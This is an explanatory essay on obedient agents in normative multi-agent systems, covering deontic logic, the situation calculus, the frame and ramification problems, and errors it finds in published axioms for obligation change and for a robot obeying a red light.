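# Obedient agents and social constraints in normative multi-agent systems

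## What is a social constraint, and what does it mean to obey one?

A normative multi-agent system is a group of computer programs or robots that act in a shared environment under rules they are able to break. Self-driving vehicles under traffic law are one example. The designer of such a system has to decide whether to make violations impossible, punish them, or build agents that do not commit them.

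*Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus* (Demolombe and Pozos Parra, 2009) models agents that could violate social constraints but do not, and introduces the idea with a bus driver at an intersection. In a traffic jam, the driver stops because other vehicles fill the road ahead and two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. At a red light, he stops even though the road ahead is clear. The two stops look the same to an onlooker, but if he had kept driving, he would have hit something in the jam, whereas he would probably have got across at the light.

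The jam illustrates a *state constraint*, a condition that physical law makes true in every situation. The red light illustrates a *social constraint*, a rule that an agent can physically break and that comes from convention, law or some other normative system. A *normative system* is a set of norms together with whatever creates, changes and enforces them. Demolombe and Pozos Parra use "obligation" to mean the same as "social constraint".

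### Norms and violations

A *norm* is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission addressed to agents. Logicians study all three in deontic logic, and in its standard version one of them is enough to define the other two. In the definitions given by Claßen and Delgrande in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Oφ means "it ought to be that φ", φ is permissible when there is no obligation that φ be false (Pφ = ¬O¬φ), and φ is prohibited when it is not permissible (Fφ = ¬Pφ). So "the bus must not be in the intersection on red" and "the bus ought to be somewhere other than the intersection on red" express the same norm.

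A *violation* is an action or state that a norm in force forbids. Claßen and Delgrande distinguish norms about what an agent ought to do from norms about how things ought to be, and place the earlier work of Demolombe and Pozos Parra in the second group: a vehicle may be in the intersection while the light is green, and loses that permission when the light turns red. On that reading, a bus that entered the intersection on green and got stuck there is in violation as soon as the light changes, even though its driver did nothing wrong by entering.

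*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) distinguishes conventions, social norms and legal norms partly by what happens when someone breaks one. Keeping to the right on a crowded pavement is a convention, and anyone who ignores it bumps into people. Someone who stops to chat in the middle of the street breaks a social norm and may suffer no direct harm, but passers-by complain. An authority can fine someone who breaks a legal norm. These differences do not matter for the 2009 definition of a social constraint, since in each case the agent could have done otherwise.

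What the agent could have done depends partly on how people have built its surroundings. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a school that forbids parents to park in front of its gate. If the school puts a barrier around the space, nobody can break the rule any more, and the ban now limits drivers much as the traffic jam limits the bus. They call such a norm *regimented*.

An agent may also be able to do something it is not permitted to do when the act is not physical. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, a tutorial on specifying such systems, Artikis and Pitt separate three senses of "can": an agent may be physically capable of an act, it may hold an office that gives the act its official effect, and it may have permission. In their model of a committee vote, the chair has the power to close the ballot for as long as voting is open, but has permission to do so only after more than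 ten units of time have passed. If the chair closes the ballot early, the closure still takes effect, but the chair incurs a sanction, which leads to a penalty only if somebody objects. Artikis and Pitt use "social constraints" more broadly than Demolombe and Pozos Parra do, to cover offices, powers and sanctions as well as obligations, but both pairs distinguish what is the case from what ought to be the case.

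### Agents, and obedient ones

An *agent*, in this literature, is a program or robot that operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) start from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's account, in which an agent also reacts to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents interacting in one environment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes such a system as normative when norms explicitly influence the agents' behaviour, so that they reason about obligations, permissions and prohibitions as well as goals and strategies. For example, two warehouse robots that swerve to avoid each other form a multi-agent system. If they are also given a rule that the loaded robot has right of way, which either robot could ignore, the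 system becomes normative.

An *obedient agent* is one designed to choose only actions that respect the social constraints it believes apply. A robot's belief, here, is a sentence in its stored description of the world, and it may be false. Demolombe and Pozos Parra accept that a robot can violate a constraint if it does not know its own position or the colour of the light. Because the definition concerns only how the agent chooses, a robot with a broken camera may run a red light and still be obedient.

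Obedience is therefore narrower than the compliance engineers need once agents are running. The research agenda *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that automated checking against building codes treats compliance as a property of a design document, verified once before construction, but that a population of agents making decisions every day needs compliance as a property of behaviour, checked continuously. An obedient design helps agents comply, but somebody still has to monitor what they do.

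Knowing the rule is also not enough to make an agent obedient, since many drivers who run red lights know the highway code. Demolombe and Pozos Parra give a formula for a robot that believes it is obliged to stay off a crossing when the light is red. They point out that the formula represents the robot's understanding of the obligation, but not an obedient attitude towards it.

### A robot on a rail track

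Stating this exactly requires a language for actions and their results. Demolombe and Pozos Parra use Ray Reiter's version of the *situation calculus*, a logical language that John McCarthy introduced in 1963. Their example is a robot on a rail track that can move one unit forward (*adv*) or one unit back (*rev*).

A *situation* is a sequence of actions from a starting point, S₀. The term do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. For example, do(adv, S₀) is the situation after the robot takes one step forward, and do(rev, do(adv, S₀)) is the situation after it then takes one step back. The robot is back where it began, but this situation differs from S₀ because it includes the two actions. This is useful for representing rules, since what an agent ought to do often depends on what it has already done.

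A *fluent* is a property whose truth can change from one situation to the next. For now, the robot's only fluent is position(x, s), which is true when the robot is at point x in situation s.

It is harder to describe what *adv* leaves unchanged than what it changes. The change is simple, since a robot at 3 that moves forward is then at 4. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difficulty with two actions, painting an object and moving it. Suppose that a red object is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But from the two rules "painting changes colour" and "moving changes position", classical logic yields only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that the move changed its colour again.

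A designer can add the missing statements by hand, specifying that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are called *frame axioms*. With M actions and N properties, a designer needs nearly M × N of them, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A hundred actions and a hundred properties would require close to ten thousand axioms. The *frame problem* is the problem of stating compactly what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the problem in this narrow, technical form as more or less solved.

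Reiter's solution, which Demolombe and Pozos Parra adopt, works fluent by fluent. For each fluent F the designer lists every condition under which an action makes F true, and calls the list γ⁺. A second list, γ⁻, holds every condition under which an action makes F false. The designer then assumes that both lists are complete and combines them in a single *successor state axiom*:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

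F holds after action a exactly when either a made F true, or F was already true and a did not make it false. The second condition covers everything that stays the same, so the designer writes one axiom for each fluent instead of one for each pair of action and fluent. This depends on the completeness assumption. If the designer forgets that a gust of wind can also push the robot, the axiom will give the wrong position for the robot.

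For the robot's position, in a slightly shortened but equivalent form, the axiom makes position(x, do(a, s)) true exactly when one of three conditions is met:

1. the action was *adv*, and the robot was at x − 1 in s;
2. the action was *rev*, and the robot was at x + 1 in s;
3. the robot was already at x in s, and the action was neither of those two moves.

Suppose the robot starts at point 3 and nowhere else, and performs *adv*. For x = 4, the first condition requires that the action was *adv* and that the robot was at 3. Both are true, so the robot is now at 4. For x = 3, all three conditions fail. The first requires that the robot was at 2, the second requires that the action was *rev*, and the third requires that the robot was at 3 and did not move. So position(3, do(adv, S₀)) is false, meaning the robot is no longer at 3.

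Suppose the robot then performs *sense*, a third action from the same paper, which reads the robot's own position. For x = 4, the first two conditions fail because the action is neither *adv* nor *rev*. The third holds because the robot was at 4 and the action did not move it. The robot therefore stays at 4, with no need for a separate axiom that sensing leaves its position unchanged.

The bus driver's two reasons for stopping can now be told apart in the formalism. The state constraint that Demolombe and Pozos Parra use is that the robot is in only one place:

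position(x, s) ∧ position(x′, s) → x = x′

If this is true at the start, the axiom above keeps it true for good, since each move shifts the single position by one and every other action leaves it alone. To check a state constraint is to prove that it follows from the theory of the robot's actions. The social constraint, for a crossing at point x, has much the same look:

traffic_light(x, red, s) → ¬position(x, s)

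Suppose there is a crossing at point 4 with a red light, and the robot's moves do not affect the light. The robot performs *adv* from point 3. By the position axiom it is then at 4, as before, and the light is still red, so the formula is false in do(adv, S₀). This situation is a violation, but it does not contradict the theory, because the theory describes what the robot is able to do, and the robot is able to make this move.

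### Two aims

If the rule can be false of the real world, deontic logic's usual approach is to treat it as true of an *ideal world*, a possible world in which every obligation in force is met. Demolombe and Pozos Parra therefore rewrite the rule so that its second half reads O¬position(x, s). The rewritten rule means that when the light at x is red, ideally the robot is not at x. They chose not to represent how the ideal world evolves as agents act, which they note requires its own solution to the frame problem. They state their own aim as follows: "Our concern is the design of obedient agents, i.e. agents respecting social constraints."

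Four years before declining this approach, Pozos-Parra and Demolombe had used it in *The Chisholm paradox and the situation calculus*. That paper treated obligations as fluents with their own successor state axioms, to handle a well-known puzzle about duties that depend on whether an agent has met another duty.

Under that first aim, a designer has to build a theory of the obligations themselves, specifying which actions create an obligation and which end it, and ensuring that all other actions leave it in place. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, still pursue this aim, with legal contracts in mind. In their running example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked, which persists until something explicitly stops it. The frame problem arises again here because, as Kalala and colleagues observe, paying a fine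 should settle that fine without affecting the payer's other contracts. A finished theory of this kind would let a designer work out what is obligatory after any sequence of actions. It would apply equally to agents that keep their obligations and agents that ignore them, so predicting what any agent will actually do would require something more.

Under the second aim, the designer builds the agent by giving it beliefs about the world, including the light, and a fixed rule that links those beliefs to its next move. The robot's rule is to stay put whenever it believes there is a red light at the next point on the track. The purpose is to ensure that a planner searching for a route to some goal selects only socially acceptable actions. Demolombe and Pozos Parra state at the start their assumption that the agent has decided to respect social conventions. The light changes from one situation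 to the next and the agent has to keep track of it, but the rule about red lights and the decision to follow it stay the same throughout.

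## What would it take to model how the ideal world changes?

A designer who wants a theory of obligations has to specify which situations count as ideal and how that set changes when somebody acts. Standard deontic logic defines obligation in terms of ideal situations. Hilpinen and McNamara's *Deontic Logic* dates the full emergence of modern deontic logic to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s, and the standard systems to the 1960s. Specifying how the ideal situations change is a frame problem, and has proved harder than specifying which situations are ideal. The most recent attempt, from 2026, fails when an agent does what it is obliged to do.

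### Obligation as truth in every ideal situation

In standard deontic logic, φ is obligatory in a situation if φ is true in every situation that is ideal relative to it. Suppose the robot is at point 3, the light at point 4 is red, and we compare three situations that differ only in whether the robot is at 2, 3 or 4. Under the rule about red lights, the situations with the robot at 2 and at 3 are ideal, and the one with the robot at 4 is not. The robot is off the crossing in both ideal situations, so it is obliged to be off the crossing. It is at 3 in only one of them, so it may be at 3 but doesn't have to be.

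If the robot drives onto the crossing, the same situations can remain ideal, although the robot's own situation is not one of them. The definition therefore still applies while an agent is breaking a rule, but duties that arise only because of a violation cause well-known puzzles.

Some reasoning about duties follows directly from the definition. If an agent is obliged to lock a door and obliged to notify the manager, it does both in every ideal situation, so it is obliged to do both. Anything that follows logically from an obligatory statement is also obligatory.

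The definition fails if no situation is ideal, because every statement is then true in all ideal situations, just as every passenger on an empty bus has paid the fare. The robot would be obliged both to be on the crossing and to be off it. Standard deontic logic prevents this with a condition called *seriality*, which requires that for every situation, at least one situation is ideal relative to it.

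### A second frame problem

To express this in the situation calculus, Kalala and colleagues use a relation O(s′, s), which means that s′ is ideal relative to s. (Their term is "deontically accessible from s".) They then define obligation as

Oblg(φ, s) ≝ ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

where φ[s′] is the statement φ evaluated in s′. For example, Oblg(locked(D), s) means that door D is locked in every situation that is ideal relative to s.

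The construction comes from Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque's 1993 account of knowledge in the situation calculus, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every situation that, as far as it knows, could be the actual one. Kalala and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has the same form, and that only further conditions on O distinguish obligation from knowledge. Knowledge normally requires the actual situation to be among the alternatives, because nobody can know something false. If obligation required this too, nobody could break a rule. Kalala and colleagues instead require seriality and that every ideal situation be ideal relative to itself, so that whatever is obligatory in an ideal situation is also true there.

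The relation also requires the formalism to have many initial situations instead of one, each with its own tree of possible futures. Like S₀, the situations that are ideal relative to it must be ones in which nobody has acted yet, but the facts in them may differ. For example, the door might be locked in one and unlocked in another.

O is a fluent because the situations that count as ideal can differ from one situation to the next. Suppose the robot is waiting at the red light and performs *sense*. The axiom for position keeps it at point 3, and a similar axiom can keep the light red. But neither axiom mentions O, so they don't determine which situations are ideal after the robot has sensed its position. Both axioms are consistent with the robot now being obliged to be on the crossing.

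Adding a statement for every such pairing of an action with a duty would bring back the long list that Reiter's method was meant to avoid. His axioms for the physical world don't help, because duties and physical facts change independently. For example, the light can turn green and end the robot's duty without moving the robot. O therefore needs its own successor state axiom.

### Storing duties one at a time

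One way to avoid an axiom for O is to give each duty its own fluent. *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus* (Demolombe and Herzig, 2004) moves toward this by restricting obligations to simple ones, each concerning a single atomic fact or its negation. It then applies Reiter's completeness assumption to duties, assuming a complete list of the actions and circumstances that can change an obligation. Pozos-Parra and Demolombe followed a year later with obligation fluents.

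In the door example, a fluent ObligedLocked(d, s) can stand for the duty to have door d locked, which unlocking creates and locking ends. Reiter's scheme then gives

ObligedLocked(d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock(d) ∨ (ObligedLocked(d, s) ∧ a ≠ lock(d))

Suppose an agent unlocks door D and then walks to its desk. To find out whether the agent still has to get D locked, a program works backwards from the last action. Walking is neither unlock(D) nor lock(D), so it doesn't change the duty. The action before that was unlock(D), which put the duty in force. If the agent then locks D, the formula becomes false and the duty ends, but duties concerning other doors don't change. Reiter called this reasoning back to the start *regression*. Pozos-Parra and Demolombe expected existing results on automated reasoning to make their version practical to implement.

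The drawback of this method is that the duties have no logical connection with one another. A duty to lock the door or post a guard does not concern a single fact, so it has no fluent. If the agent is obliged to lock door A and obliged to lock door B, the duty to have both locked doesn't follow unless the designer adds it. A careless designer could also make it obligatory both to have a door locked and to have it unlocked. The definition in terms of ideal situations avoids all three problems, as long as there is at least one ideal situation.

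Demolombe's 2004 work also used ideal situations. According to Kalala and colleagues, the paper with Herzig and a shorter one by Demolombe, *From Belief Change to Obligation Change in the Situation Calculus* (2004), rank the alternatives to a situation by how ideal they are. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the alternatives at the top level. The designer must therefore specify the alternatives and assign their levels.

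In *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* (2014), van Benthem and Liu work outside the situation calculus and model agents' preferences as an order of better and worse worlds. They model changes in obligation as changes to this order, which events such as commands can trigger. One operation they describe, *radical upgrade*, was designed for changes of belief, where the order ranks worlds by plausibility. Upgrading with φ moves every world where φ is true above every world where it is false and keeps the old order within each group.

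When worlds are ranked from better to worse, an upgrade with "the door is locked" moves every world with a locked door above all the others. If whatever is true in the best worlds is obligatory, the command has created a duty. The upgrade removes no worlds, so as long as there are finitely many, some world is always best and the problem of the empty bus cannot arise.

Radical upgrades cannot simply release an agent from a duty, however. After the command, any world with a locked door is strictly better than any world without one. A later upgrade can reverse the order of two such worlds but can never make them equal or incomparable. The door will therefore always be locked in all the best worlds or unlocked in all of them, and the agent will be obliged to have it that way. A designer would need a different operation to leave the agent free.

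### One axiom for all duties

Kalala and colleagues keep the situation calculus but drop the levels of ideality, so a situation either is ideal relative to another or is not. Their axiom for O divides actions into three kinds. In the formulas below, Φ_F(a, s) is the right-hand side of the successor state axiom for a fluent F, so it is true exactly when F is true after action a in situation s.

An *ordinary* action neither creates nor ends a duty. Their example is walking to a door. The situations that are ideal afterwards are the ones that were ideal before, with the same action added:

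O(s′, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s* (O(s*, s) ∧ s′ = do(a, s*))

An *obligation-producing* action creates a duty to make some fluent F true. Unlocking a door is one, and F is then "the door is locked". Here the ideal situations don't copy what the agent did. They come from performing any action a′ that leaves F true:

O(s′, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s*, a′ (O(s*, s) ∧ s′ = do(a′, s*) ∧ Φ_F(a′, s*))

While the actual agent unlocks the door, the agent in an ideal situation might lock it, or do something else if it is already locked. The door is locked in every resulting ideal situation, so the agent is obliged to have it locked.

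An *obligation-releasing* action ends a duty by fulfilling it. In the example, locking the door creates a further duty to notify a manager, and notifying the manager ends it. Kalala and colleagues again copy the agent's action in the ideal situations, but keep only the copies in which F is false. They reason that F is no longer obligatory if it is false in an ideal situation.

They combine these formulas in a single axiom and state a theorem with three claims:

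1. After an obligation-producing action for F, F is obligatory.
2. If F is obligatory and the next action leaves F true, F is no longer obligatory.
3. If F is obligatory and the next action leaves F false, F is still obligatory.

The paper includes a proof only for the claim that duties stop. It omits the proof about their creation for lack of space and describes the proof about their persistence as similar to the included one.

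### Does fulfilling a duty end it?

The following check uses the paper's printed formulas but is not in the paper. An agent has locked a door, is obliged to notify the manager, and now does so. Here *notified* is short for the fluent that becomes true when the manager has been told.

Before the agent acts, *notified* is true in every ideal situation because it is obligatory. When the agent performs *notify*, *notified* becomes true in the agent's own situation, so the duty should end. The candidates for the new ideal situations are the results of performing *notify* in the old ones, and the axiom keeps only those in which *notified* is false. But *notify* always makes *notified* true, so the axiom excludes every candidate and no situation is ideal.

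Every statement is then obligatory, as on the empty bus. The agent is still obliged to notify the manager, contrary to the theorem, and it is also obliged both to leave the door locked and to leave it unlocked. After a single fulfilled duty, everything stays obligatory whatever the agent does later, because each part of the axiom builds the new ideal situations by adding an action to old ones, and there are no old ones left.

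The proof of the theorem misses this because it assumes that some situation is ideal after the action and then derives that F is false there. A proof that F has stopped being obligatory must also show that such a situation exists. A separate theorem by Kalala and colleagues seems to show this, since it states that if seriality holds at the start, it holds after any executable sequence of actions. In proving it, they note that a situation must meet "further conditions" in the axiom to be ideal, but then infer that the new situation is ideal without checking those conditions, which include the requirement that F be false.

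The problem with notifying managers can also arise for any obligatory fluent whose changes, like those of *locked*, depend only on which action an agent performs. If an ordinary action makes the fluent true or leaves it true, then by the same argument no situation remains ideal.

Suppose instead that the action makes the fluent false, as when an agent with a duty to have the door locked presses the button that opens it. The axiom requires the duty to persist, so it keeps only those copies of the old ideal situations in which the door is locked. But pressing the button leaves the door unlocked in every copy, so again none qualifies. The ideal situations survive an ordinary action only if the duty is still unmet and the action has no effect on it.

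### Why copying the agent's actions causes trouble

These failures all come from the formula for ordinary actions, which copies what the agent does into every ideal situation. Copying is right for knowledge, since an agent that knows it has walked to a door should consider possible only situations in which it is at the door. For obligation, the same formula makes being at the door a duty, because the agent ends up there in every ideal situation. Yet Kalala and colleagues describe this action as introducing no new obligation.

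An obligation to stand where one is already standing can contradict a rule, as it does for the robot at the red light. Suppose the robot is at point 3 in every ideal situation and moves forward. If the designer treats moving as an ordinary action, the robot also moves forward in every ideal situation and ends up on the crossing in all of them. The robot has run the light, yet the formula for ordinary actions obliges it to be on the crossing, which the rule forbids.

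The single axiom, as printed, has another fault, which hides the collapse. Its part for obligation-producing actions is a list of conditions of the form "if the agent unlocks a door, then …" and "if the agent locks a door, then …". When the agent does neither, these conditions are all trivially true, so the axiom allows any action a′ in the ideal situations. Taken literally, it leaves many ideal situations after the agent notifies the manager.

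But then duties no longer persist. Suppose the agent has a duty to have the door locked and walks away from it. The ideal situations now include one in which the agent pressed the button instead, provided it was at the door in at least one ideal situation beforehand. The door is unlocked in that situation, so walking away cancels the duty. The check on *notify* assumes the obvious correction of applying that list only to actions that produce duties.

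Even with the correction, creating one duty can erase another. Suppose the agent is obliged to have door A locked and unlocks door B. The new ideal situations may include any action that leaves B locked. If B was already locked in an ideal situation where the agent was standing at A, one such action is to press the button for A. Door A is then unlocked in one of the ideal situations, so the duty concerning A disappears because the agent unlocked B. A solution to the frame problem is supposed to prevent this kind of interference between unrelated duties.

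The door example has two smaller errors. The axiom for *locked* doesn't list unlocking among the actions that make a door stop being locked, so a door that the agent has just unlocked still counts as locked. The axiom for O classes locking as obligation-producing because it creates the duty to notify the manager. Its clause for locking covers only that new duty, so locking fails to end the duty to lock, which it is supposed to do. A designer could correct both errors without changing the method.

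Fixing the problem with copying would take a larger change. In explaining how duties end, Kalala and colleagues first require only that F be false in at least one ideal situation after the release, which is a weaker requirement than the one in their final axiom. A working axiom would have to provide such a situation even though the agent's own action makes F true, while keeping every other duty fulfilled in all the ideal situations. It would therefore have to let the agent in an ideal situation act differently from the actual agent, and specify which differences are allowed. Using a separate fluent for each duty avoids this, because ending a duty then only requires making one fluent false.

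### How long duties last

Even a repaired version of the theorem would suit only some duties. Its second claim, that F stops being obligatory as soon as F is true, is right for a duty to do something once, such as notifying a manager. But while the robot waits at point 3 for a red light, it should remain obliged to stay off the crossing until the light changes. If being off the crossing ended the duty, the robot could wait for one step and then drive through on red.

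*Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) classifies duties by when they are in force and what counts as breaking them. In a non-Markovian calculus, the effects of an action may depend on earlier situations as well as the current one. The main types are listed below, with examples added.

| Type | Example | The agent breaks it if |
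|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Open the gate at noon | the gate is not open at noon |
| Achievement | Lock the door at some point between five and six | the door is never locked between five and six |
| Maintenance | Keep the door locked all night | the door is unlocked at any point in the night |
| Perdurant | Pay a bill by the 30th, and still owe it afterwards | the bill is unpaid throughout the period up to the 30th |

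Achievement duties divide further by whether an agent can fulfil them early. A tenant can pay October's rent in September, but a guard can't make tonight's round this afternoon.

A robot that has to stay off the crossing while the light is red has a maintenance duty. Kalala and colleagues define a maintenance duty over an interval as one in which φ is both obligatory and true in every situation in the interval. This makes the duty exist only if the agent keeps it. If a door must stay locked overnight and somebody unlocks it at midnight, the formula for the duty becomes false for that night, and a program would find a violation of a duty that, under this definition, never existed. The simple remedy is to require only that φ be obligatory throughout the interval, and to check whether φ is true when testing for violations.

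The maintenance definition also conflicts with the stopping claim in the 2026 theorem. If F is obligatory in one situation and true in the next, the theorem implies that F is no longer obligatory in the second, but the maintenance definition requires it to be obligatory in both. Under the theorem, no such maintenance duty could outlast a single action. To represent the red light, an axiom for O would have to distinguish duties that end when the agent fulfils them from duties that end when circumstances change.

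With those distinctions in place, the model could record an agent's duties at each point in its history. Suppose an agent unlocks a storeroom at nine, leaves for a meeting, and locks the storeroom at ten. In the model, the duty to lock it would begin at nine, persist through the meeting even though nothing done there concerned the door, and end at ten. The duty to notify the manager would begin at ten and continue until the agent sends the message. With such a record, each party to the contracts that Kalala and colleagues have in mind would know what it owes and when each duty begins and ends.

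## How can an agent be built to obey without that model?

A robot waiting at a red light needs to decide whether to move, and it can do that without a record of all its obligations. Demolombe and Pozos Parra build the decision into the robot's beliefs about where it will be after each action. They intend a planner to treat a red light much as it would treat a blocked track, but a planner using their printed axiom will find a route through the light. The fault is in how they express the rule, and a designer can fix it without bringing back ideal situations.

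### Beliefs as fluents

A robot's beliefs can differ from the truth, so a theory of the robot has to track both. For each fluent F, Demolombe and Pozos Parra add two *belief fluents*. BF is true when the robot believes that F is true, and B¬F is true when the robot believes that F is false. Both can be false at once. For example, a robot just switched on may have no belief about whether it is at point 3.

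Each belief fluent has its own successor state axiom in Reiter's form. The one for position makes Bposition(x, do(a, s)) true exactly when one of four conditions is met:

1. the action was *adv*, and the robot believed it was at x − 1;
2. the action was *rev*, and the robot believed it was at x + 1;
3. the action was *sense*, and the robot really is at x;
4. the robot already believed it was at x, and the action was neither *adv* nor *rev*.

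The third condition refers to the robot's real position, but the others depend only on its beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes it is at 3 and moves forward will wrongly believe it is at 4. The axiom also assumes that the robot knows which action it has performed. Other agents may not know this, so their beliefs need different axioms. Demolombe and Pozos Parra give the example of a pilot who learns the robot's position only by reading a control panel. When the robot moves, the pilot's belief stays the same until the next reading.

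The usual alternative is Scherl and Levesque's account, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* (Petrick and Levesque, 2002) compares the two approaches. Under Scherl and Levesque's account, an agent reasoning about n atomic facts may have to check 2ⁿ distinguishable possibilities, which is more than a million for twenty facts. The other approach needs only forty belief fluents for twenty facts, and reasoning about how these change is no harder than reasoning about ordinary fluents.

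In return, the designer gives up beliefs that concern more than one fact. The robot can believe that the light at 5 is red, but it can't believe that one of the lights at 5 and 6 is red without believing which one. Petrick and Levesque proved that, under certain restrictions, both approaches give the same knowledge of single facts after any sequence of actions. The most demanding restriction is that whenever an agent knows that one of several things is true, now or after any future actions, it also knows which one.

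Outside those restrictions, the approaches can differ. Suppose pressing a button opens a door if the door is closed and does nothing otherwise. An agent that reasons about possible situations will know that the door is open after pressing the button, even if it didn't know beforehand whether the door was open. A robot with belief fluents may not, if under its axiom pressing the button produces this belief only when the robot believed the door was closed. Demolombe and Pozos Parra accept such limits, arguing that many applications need only beliefs about single facts. They cite Jason, a platform for programming agents, which stores beliefs in this form.

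### Indirect effects

Suppose the robot believes it is at 3 but is really at 4, and it performs *sense*. The third condition makes it believe it is at 4, but the fourth preserves its belief that it is at 3, because *sense* is neither *adv* nor *rev*. The axiom omits the fact that being at 4 rules out being at 3.

This is a case of the *ramification problem*, which is how to work out an action's indirect effects. These effects follow from constraints on the world, not from the action's description. Thielscher's *Reasoning About Actions* gives the example of a light bulb that is on exactly when a switch is closed. Closing the switch turns on the bulb, even if the action's description mentions only the switch.

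A constraint doesn't always determine what the indirect effect will be. *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997) describes a power plant in which water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working. When somebody turns on the pump, we expect water to flow. But the constraint would also be satisfied if the pump or the power supply broke at that moment, and a theory that only minimizes change doesn't determine which of the three outcomes occurs. McIlraith solves this by reading the constraint in one direction, as a statement of what makes water flow, and adding it to the conditions in the successor state axiom for water.

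Demolombe and Pozos Parra adapt this procedure. To the lists of direct causes, γ⁺ and γ⁻, they add a list ψ′ of conditions under which a constraint makes F true and a list θ′ of conditions under which a constraint makes F false:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ ψ′ ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬(γ⁻ ∨ θ′))

They use the same scheme for belief fluents. The relevant constraint is that the robot believes it is in only one place. Read in one direction, this means if the robot believes it is at y after an action, and y is not x, then it does not believe it is at x.

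This condition refers to the situation after the action, which is what the axiom is supposed to predict. McIlraith's method would replace the condition with the full axiom for position, but that axiom contains the same condition, so the replacement would never end. Her method therefore excludes such circular constraints. Demolombe and Pozos Parra replace the condition with only its direct causes, so the robot stops believing it is at x if it has just moved to another point or sensed that it is at another point. In the example, sensing that it is at 4 now ends its belief that it is at 3.

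The shortcut works for position because only one condition has to be replaced, but it fails for the pump, which has three. Replacing each condition with its direct causes gives "this action turns on the pump, repairs the pump and restores the power". No single action in the plant does all three, so under this rule turning on a working pump would never make water flow. A designer who uses the 2009 procedure would have to watch for constraints with several conditions, some of which may already be true.

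### Understanding a rule and having a habit

Demolombe and Pozos Parra first consider giving the robot a belief with the same structure as the ideal-world rule about red lights:

Bred(x, s) → BO¬position(x, s)

Here Bred(x, s) means "the robot believes that the light at x is red". With this formula, a robot at 4 that sees a red light at 5 can conclude that it ought not to be at 5. It can also conclude from the position axiom that *adv* will take it to 5. The formula gives the robot understanding but not obedience, because nothing connects the two conclusions and a planner looking for a route to 6 will still choose *adv*.

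Their alternative comes from an observation about people. Some drivers stop at a red light automatically, without thinking about the rule, because obeying it has become a habit. They give the robot a similar habit:

Bposition(x, s) ∧ Bred(x + 1, s) → Bposition(x, do(a, s))

If the robot believes it is at x and that the light at the next point is red, then after any action a, it believes it is still at x. This formula has the form of a constraint on the robot's beliefs and doesn't mention obligation, so Demolombe and Pozos Parra add it to the axiom for believed position as another condition in ψ′. It needs no replacement step because its conditions concern the situation before the action.

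To write the result compactly, let New(x, a, s) mean that one of the first three conditions in the belief axiom is met, so that the robot has just moved to x, as far as it knows, or sensed that it is there. With the quantifier over y made explicit, the extended axiom is

Bposition(x, do(a, s)) ↔ New(x, a, s) ∨ (Bposition(x, s) ∧ Bred(x + 1, s)) ∨ (Bposition(x, s) ∧ ¬[((a = *adv* ∨ a = *rev*) ∧ Bposition(x, s)) ∨ ∃y (New(y, a, s) ∧ y ≠ x)])

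The second part is the habit. The square brackets contain the two events that end an agent's belief about its position, which are moving away and learning that it is somewhere else.

The procedure produces consistent beliefs only if the theory meets five conditions. In the table below, start(F) covers every condition, direct or indirect, under which an action makes the agent believe F, and end(F) covers every condition under which an action ends that belief.

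| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | ¬(start(F) ∧ end(F)) | No action both starts and ends the belief that F is true |
| P2 | ¬(start(¬F) ∧ end(¬F)) | No action both starts and ends the belief that F is false |
| P3 | ¬(start(F) ∧ start(¬F)) | No action starts both beliefs |
| P4 | BF ∧ start(¬F) → end(F) | An agent that comes to believe F is false stops believing it is true |
| P5 | B¬F ∧ start(F) → end(¬F) | An agent that comes to believe F is true stops believing it is false |

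### A robot in two places

Demolombe and Pozos Parra do not work through what the extended axiom predicts at a red light. Suppose the robot believes it is at 4 and that the light at 5 is red, and it performs *adv*. Substituting these values into the axiom gives two results:

- For x = 5, New(5, *adv*, s) is true, because the robot moved forward and believed it was at 4. So it now believes it is at 5.
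- For x = 4, the habit applies, because the robot believed it was at 4 and that the light at 5 was red. So it still believes it is at 4.

The robot believes it is in two places, which the uniqueness constraint forbids. P1 fails for x = 4 because the habit starts the belief that the robot is at 4 and moving away ends it. P3 also fails, because a companion axiom for B¬position makes the robot believe it is not at 4 whenever it moves away from there, so it holds both beliefs.

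P1 to P5 are assumptions, so the procedure has no guarantees for theories that violate them. But this theory, the paper's own example, violates them in exactly the situation the rule is meant for.

The axiom also fails to stop the robot. A planner looking for a route to 6 checks whether the robot would believe it was at 6 after performing *adv* twice. After the first move, the robot believes it is at both 4 and 5. After the second, New(6, *adv*, s) is true because the robot believed it was at 5. The planner accepts the plan and sends the robot through the red light.

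A program written directly from the axiom would give no warning, because it would return yes for each position queried. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which studies actions that update a store of facts, requires a system to detect any contradiction between an action's effects and its constraints instead of silently repairing it. Trying to prove P1 before running the robot would also reveal the problem, because the attempt would fail.

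A designer could remove the contradiction by letting the habit override the move. At a red light, *adv* would then keep the robot's belief that it is at 4 without adding the belief that it is at 5, so *adv* would make no progress in a planner's search for a route to 6.

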